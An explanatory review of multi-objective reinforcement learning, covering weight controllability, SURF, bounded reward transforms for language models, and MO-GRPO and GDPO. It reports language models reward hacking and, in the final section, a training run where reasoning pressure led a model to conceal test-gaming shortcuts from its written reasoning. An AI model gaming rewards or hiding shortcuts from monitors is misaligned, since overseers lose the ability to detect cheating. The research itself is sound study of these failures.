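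de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, therefore test each objective directly. They run a policy with 30 different sets of weights and rank the runs twice, by the objective's weight and by its return. The correlation between the rankings is 1 if more weight always brings a higher return, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.

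They tested a version of PPO that takes the weights as input on three games: Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights. They trained 30 policies of each kind per game and evaluated the best one.

| Game | Correlation for each objective | Hypervolume with weights as input | Hypervolume of ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
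| Snake | Death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Team battle | Experience 0.74, death 0.52, towers 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.33 |

In Tetris, all three weights worked as intended. When the researchers moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, the policy soon rotated pieces much more often. In Snake, raising the weight on the corpse reward lowered the return from it, and the weight on food had no clear effect. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect. Ordinary PPO had the larger hypervolume in both Snake and the battle game, although it offered no control over its behaviour.

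The researchers suggest that a low correlation may come from the reward design or the game itself, not always from failed training. If two objectives nearly always rise and fall together, for instance, no policy can trade one for the other. The results also show that flexibility can reduce performance, since ordinary PPO tended to reach better outcomes than the policy that had to handle every set of weights.

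### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced behaviour

Equal changes in a weight can produce very unequal changes in behaviour, even if the policy responds in the right direction. Suppose the best outcomes on two objectives lie on a quarter circle, but the designer records the first objective in units ten times smaller, which makes its numbers ten times larger. The designer then tries weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the first objective. The first increase moves the best outcome through 73 of the quarter circle's 90 degrees, and the other three increases cover only the remaining 17, so four of the five policies would behave almost identically.

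*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by measuring distance along the front. The program starts with evenly spaced weights and partly trains a policy for each. It measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, estimates how far along the front each weight leads, and chooses new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths. It then continues training and repeats the process. A user can also ask for a particular position, such as a quarter of the way along.

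The researchers compared the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes with the shortest. A ratio of 1 means perfectly even spacing.

| Task | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.2 | 1.5 |
| Gathering fish and wood | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 75 ± 97 | 3.8 ± 3.8 |

In a language-model task that balanced the quality of summaries against their accuracy, the ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but SURF's standard deviation was 5.4.

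The method needs behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights, because if the best policy jumps from one outcome to another, no choice of weights will produce the outcomes in between. Jiang and colleagues prove their results for policies penalised for straying from a reference policy, which keeps their choices partly random. This is presumably why a weighted sum can produce intermediate outcomes in Deep Sea Treasure, where it otherwise finds only the nearest and farthest treasures.

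Which policies count as evenly spaced also depends on the units, just as a weight does. If the designer measures fuel in grams instead of kilograms, a small difference in fuel becomes a long distance along the front, and SURF will train more policies that differ mainly in fuel use.

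## Language models: combining reward scores without letting one dominate

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, an episode is one answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. The model usually receives a single score, at the end of the answer. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can check the result and give 1 or 0. Helpfulness cannot be checked this way, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the language model learns to write answers with higher numbers. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its behaviour at the start of training.

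Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry rule. If answer A scores x points more than answer B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which is the sigmoid function. A lead of 2.2 points means a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, 4.6 points means 99 per cent and 6.9 points means 99.9 per cent. The score has no upper limit. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent earns 2.3 points, as much as going from 50 to 91 per cent, although hardly any reader would notice the first improvement.

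An unbounded score also rewards the language model for finding answers that the reward model misjudges. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from models trained on raw scores. One model, asked for slides about microchips in aerospace, wrote of "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, described beaches and resorts at length but gave no comparison.

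### A score that levels off

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before training. They choose a reference answer that is good enough, subtract its score, and take the logarithm of the sigmoid:

transformed score = ln σ(score − reference score).

The transformed score approaches its upper limit of 0 as the raw score rises far above the reference, so further gains add almost nothing. It has no lower bound, and far below the reference it falls by about one point for each point the raw score drops.

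The ceiling reduces how strongly training favours a better answer over one that is already good. With the penalty for drifting, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/penalty strength), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If people would prefer two answers to the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, and the penalty strength is 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by about 1.01.

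When there are several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues transform each score and then add the results. The table shows four answers, with each score measured relative to its own reference. The last column uses the plain sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues apply to a single score.

| Two scores | Raw sum | Sum of log-sigmoids | Sum of sigmoids |
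|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| 5 and −1 | 4 | −1.32 | 1.26 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| 10 and −10 | 0 | −10.00 | 1.00 |

The first two answers have the same raw sum, but the balanced one has a clearly higher sum of log-sigmoids. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The first answer has an 88 per cent chance of beating each reference, so its chance of beating both is 0.88 × 0.88, or 78 per cent. For the second answer, the chance is 0.99 × 0.27, or 27 per cent. The sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every count.

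This interpretation assumes that the judgements on different properties are independent for a given answer. If two reward models measured nearly the same thing, an answer with a 50 per cent chance on each would have a joint probability close to 50 per cent, but the formula would give 25 per cent. The shared property would count twice, as it would in a weighted sum.

In Wang and colleagues' method, the designer sets priorities by choosing the reference answers, much as the plasma engineers did by choosing good and bad values. The transformed scores aren't weighted. A lower reference for helpfulness lets that score level off sooner, which leaves more of the training effort for harmlessness. A generic refusal such as "I can't answer that" can be the reference for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, so for helpfulness the researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model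 and used the score that 85 per cent of them fell below. They lowered this to 75 per cent when training for both properties at once, because the scores were less likely to level off too early on the harder combined task.

They compared the method with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed scores gave more successes at every distance from the starting model. With raw scores, success fell once the model had drifted far, the usual sign of reward hacking.

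The advantage also appeared in a test without training, which sampled up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Such answers can't differ much from the model's normal behaviour, so the benefit probably came from the preference for balance. In separate tests of one property at a time, the transformation reduced two habits that raise reward scores: formatting answers as lists, and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

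The formula needed both of its steps. Subtracting a reference score alone made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Taking the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse. A reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its zero point can differ between prompts, and a score of 3 may be excellent for one question and poor for another.

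In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams trained separate reward models for principles such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and compared several rules for combining their scores. Combining the scores worked better than training one reward model for everything, but the choice of rule did not appear to matter much. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line close to the reference and so ranks answers almost exactly as a plain sum does. The rules rank answers differently only when one score is much higher than another or when training pushes a score to an extreme.

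### Bounding the score at both ends

Fu and colleagues argue for two design principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses the sigmoid without the logarithm:

reward = average of σ(score − reference score) over the reference answers.

The reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer from the starting model, so it stays between 0 and 1. One reference per prompt turned out to be enough. At the start of training, the two answers score about the same. The reward rises fastest at that point, with one extra point of raw score adding about 0.25. The slope falls to 0.10 when the new answer scores two points above the reference, and to 0.007 at five points.

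The first principle mainly helps the critic, which learns less well when returns are large and variable, as in the Atari games. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return can't exceed 1/(1−γ)². This bound is weak because it allows a variance of one million at their discount factor of 0.999. A much tighter limit follows from the fact that the score arrives only once, so its contribution to the return lies between 0 and 1 and has a variance of at most 0.25.

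In the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using PPO and about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. These are the results for some of the methods after one pass through the data, with win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 |
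| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed completely even though it limits every reward. The limits depend on the running mean, so they presumably rose when the model found a way to raise its scores. A fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum worked well for one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass, while the sigmoid's win rate held steady.

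The log-sigmoid's poor result may not contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared models that had drifted equally far from their starting points. Fu and colleagues gave every method the same weak penalty for drifting, so a reward with a steeper slope could push its model further. The log-sigmoid is steeper than the sigmoid at high scores, partly because its reference is a better answer. For example, if its reference scores one point higher than the sigmoid's, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.27 and the sigmoid's is 0.10 at a score two points above the sigmoid's reference. A stronger penalty might have helped, since with raw scores, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate even though it lowered the reward model's score.

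The sigmoid is flat at the bottom as well as the top, so when a designer adds several sigmoid scores, a disastrous answer is penalised little more than a poor one. In the earlier table, scores of 10 and −10 give the same sum of sigmoids as two average scores, but a far lower sum of log-sigmoids. The sigmoid's lower bound makes the critic's task easier, but it also limits the penalty for a very harmful answer.

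### What levelling off throws away

The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at high scores, so it almost erases real differences between good answers. If one answer scores 5 and another 7, their sigmoid rewards are 0.993 and 0.999, and training barely favours the better one.

Fu and colleagues checked whether those differences were real by comparing the reward model's predicted preferences with DeepSeek-V3's judgements. The predictions followed the judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. Above that, a higher prediction no longer reliably meant a better answer. Much of the difference that the curve discards is therefore error for this reward model, but a more accurate one would lose more real differences in quality.

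Some evidence suggests that the sigmoid can reduce performance when raw scores are safe to use. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained reward hacking, and with one algorithm it ended training at a win rate of about 84 per cent on raw scores, against 81 per cent with the sigmoid. The difference is small and could be chance. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of a model saved during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

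The sigmoid helped much more where training on raw scores broke down. With PPO on another dataset, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero after about 2,600 steps on raw scores, while the sigmoid version remained stable. On that dataset, DPO, which learns directly from people's comparisons without a reward score, often did as well or better.

These win rates come from language models acting as judges, which could have blind spots too. Two researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from one experiment by hand. They preferred the trained model in 70 and 71.5 per cent of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 per cent, but each agreed with the judge on only about three-quarters of the individual pairs.

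### Comparing answers within a group

Many language models now train without a critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the program samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO uses the group mean in place of a critic's prediction of the reward. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, and they think this is because there is no critic to stabilise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation probably contributes too, since it partly undoes the sigmoid's levelling off. In a group of two answers with raw scores of 5 and 7, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, and they stay the same after the sigmoid squeezes the rewards to 0.993 and 0.999. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO led to reward hacking with both raw and sigmoid rewards. The win rate fell from 68 to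 52 per cent with raw scores and ended at about 62 per cent with the sigmoid.

The usual practice with several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total, so the reward that varies most within a group dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the size of this effect. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Each reward's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by the total's. This gives 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second, so the learner hardly responds to the first.

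In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results, so two unrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. This is the same remedy as rescaling each group's advantages in the legged robots. The Llama model trained this way produced Japanese, and a separate language model preferred its translations to the starting model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the model trained with GRPO.

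GRPO's English output did have the higher unweighted sum, at 1.56. The other model's Japanese translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. Separate normalisation therefore helped by changing the weights rather than by maximising the same sum better, as it did for the robot choosing a foothold.

In another test, a learner chose among 50 actions. Three rewards with very different amounts of noise all favoured the same action, so normalising them did not change the goal. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards, because the noisiest one outweighed them. With normalisation, MO-GRPO found better actions sooner.

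### Different answers, identical signals

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out another effect of adding the rewards first. Suppose each answer can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short enough, and a group contains two answers. The table shows the better answer's advantage.

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Correct, long | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
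| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Wrong, short | Correct, short | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correct, long | Wrong, short | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives an answer that is better on both rewards the same advantage as one that is better on only one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Like MO-GRPO, GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, so the answer that is better on both gets twice the advantage. GDPO then normalises the totals across all the prompts in the batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed.

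GDPO still can't separate the answers in the last row, where a gain on one reward cancels a loss on the other. With equal weights, the normalised rewards also cancel exactly in a group of three answers where two satisfy only the first reward and the third satisfies only the second. This follows from Liu and colleagues' own formula, although they give this group as an example where GDPO produces non-zero advantages.

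Skipping the division by the standard deviation also gives the first two rows different advantages (0.5 and 1). Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where models learn to call outside tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
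| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Keeping the size of the gap was not enough, since the version without the division never learned the format. The balance between the rewards may matter more. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. Of the three methods, only GDPO puts them on the same scale.

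Separate normalisation also gives rare failures more weight. Suppose that, in a group of 16 answers, 8 are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length. After GDPO divides each score by its standard deviation, an answer loses 4 points for being too long and only 1.9 for being wrong. GRPO penalises the two faults equally. As fewer answers break a limit, GDPO therefore penalises each violation more heavily, whether or not the designer wants that.

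*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used the method to train a model that answers questions by searching for information. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into programs, also uses it and gives the same reason as MO-GRPO: a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum even when the other rewards have substantial weight.

### When a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one

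Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within the limit. Both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and the correctness score dropped at first. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The model clearly exceeded it more often only when the weight was 0.25.

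Liu and colleagues say this happens because the length reward is easier to earn. The weight has so little effect because a model that stops early is certain to get the length reward. Thinking for longer increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.5, the chance would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points, and few problems allow a gain that large.

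They solve this by giving the length reward only when the answer is also correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. If a short attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the weight is 1, a long attempt earns more on average when it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. If the short attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, no long attempt can earn more on average. The reward therefore favours short answers on easy problems and long answers on hard ones. These are the results on AIME 2024, a difficult competition.

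| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changing the reward helped GRPO about as much as switching to GDPO did, and doing both worked best. With the conditional reward, lowering the weight on length also steadily raised the share of long answers, as intended.

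The evidence for GDPO is weaker on accuracy than on length. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem. On easier tests with the separate length reward, GDPO and GRPO scored within about a point of each other for the larger models, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. On programming problems with rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors, the pass rates were also nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. In one set of contest problems, 2.5 per cent of GDPO's programs had errors, compared with 3.9 per cent of GRPO's.

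### Pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes what happened to such shortcuts when training put pressure on the reasoning. The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

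During the run, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model gave no sign of in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

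If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left out 46, up from 11. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have seen a slight fall in shortcuts, although the total had risen.

A small example shows how a penalty on written reasoning can have this effect, and why a larger penalty would not help. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 30 per cent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. The expected reward is 0.3 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions, and 1 for a shortcut it does not mention. Raising the penalty to 2 lowers the reward for a mentioned shortcut to −1, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. The penalty applies to what the model writes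 about its shortcuts, so the model can avoid it and still take them.
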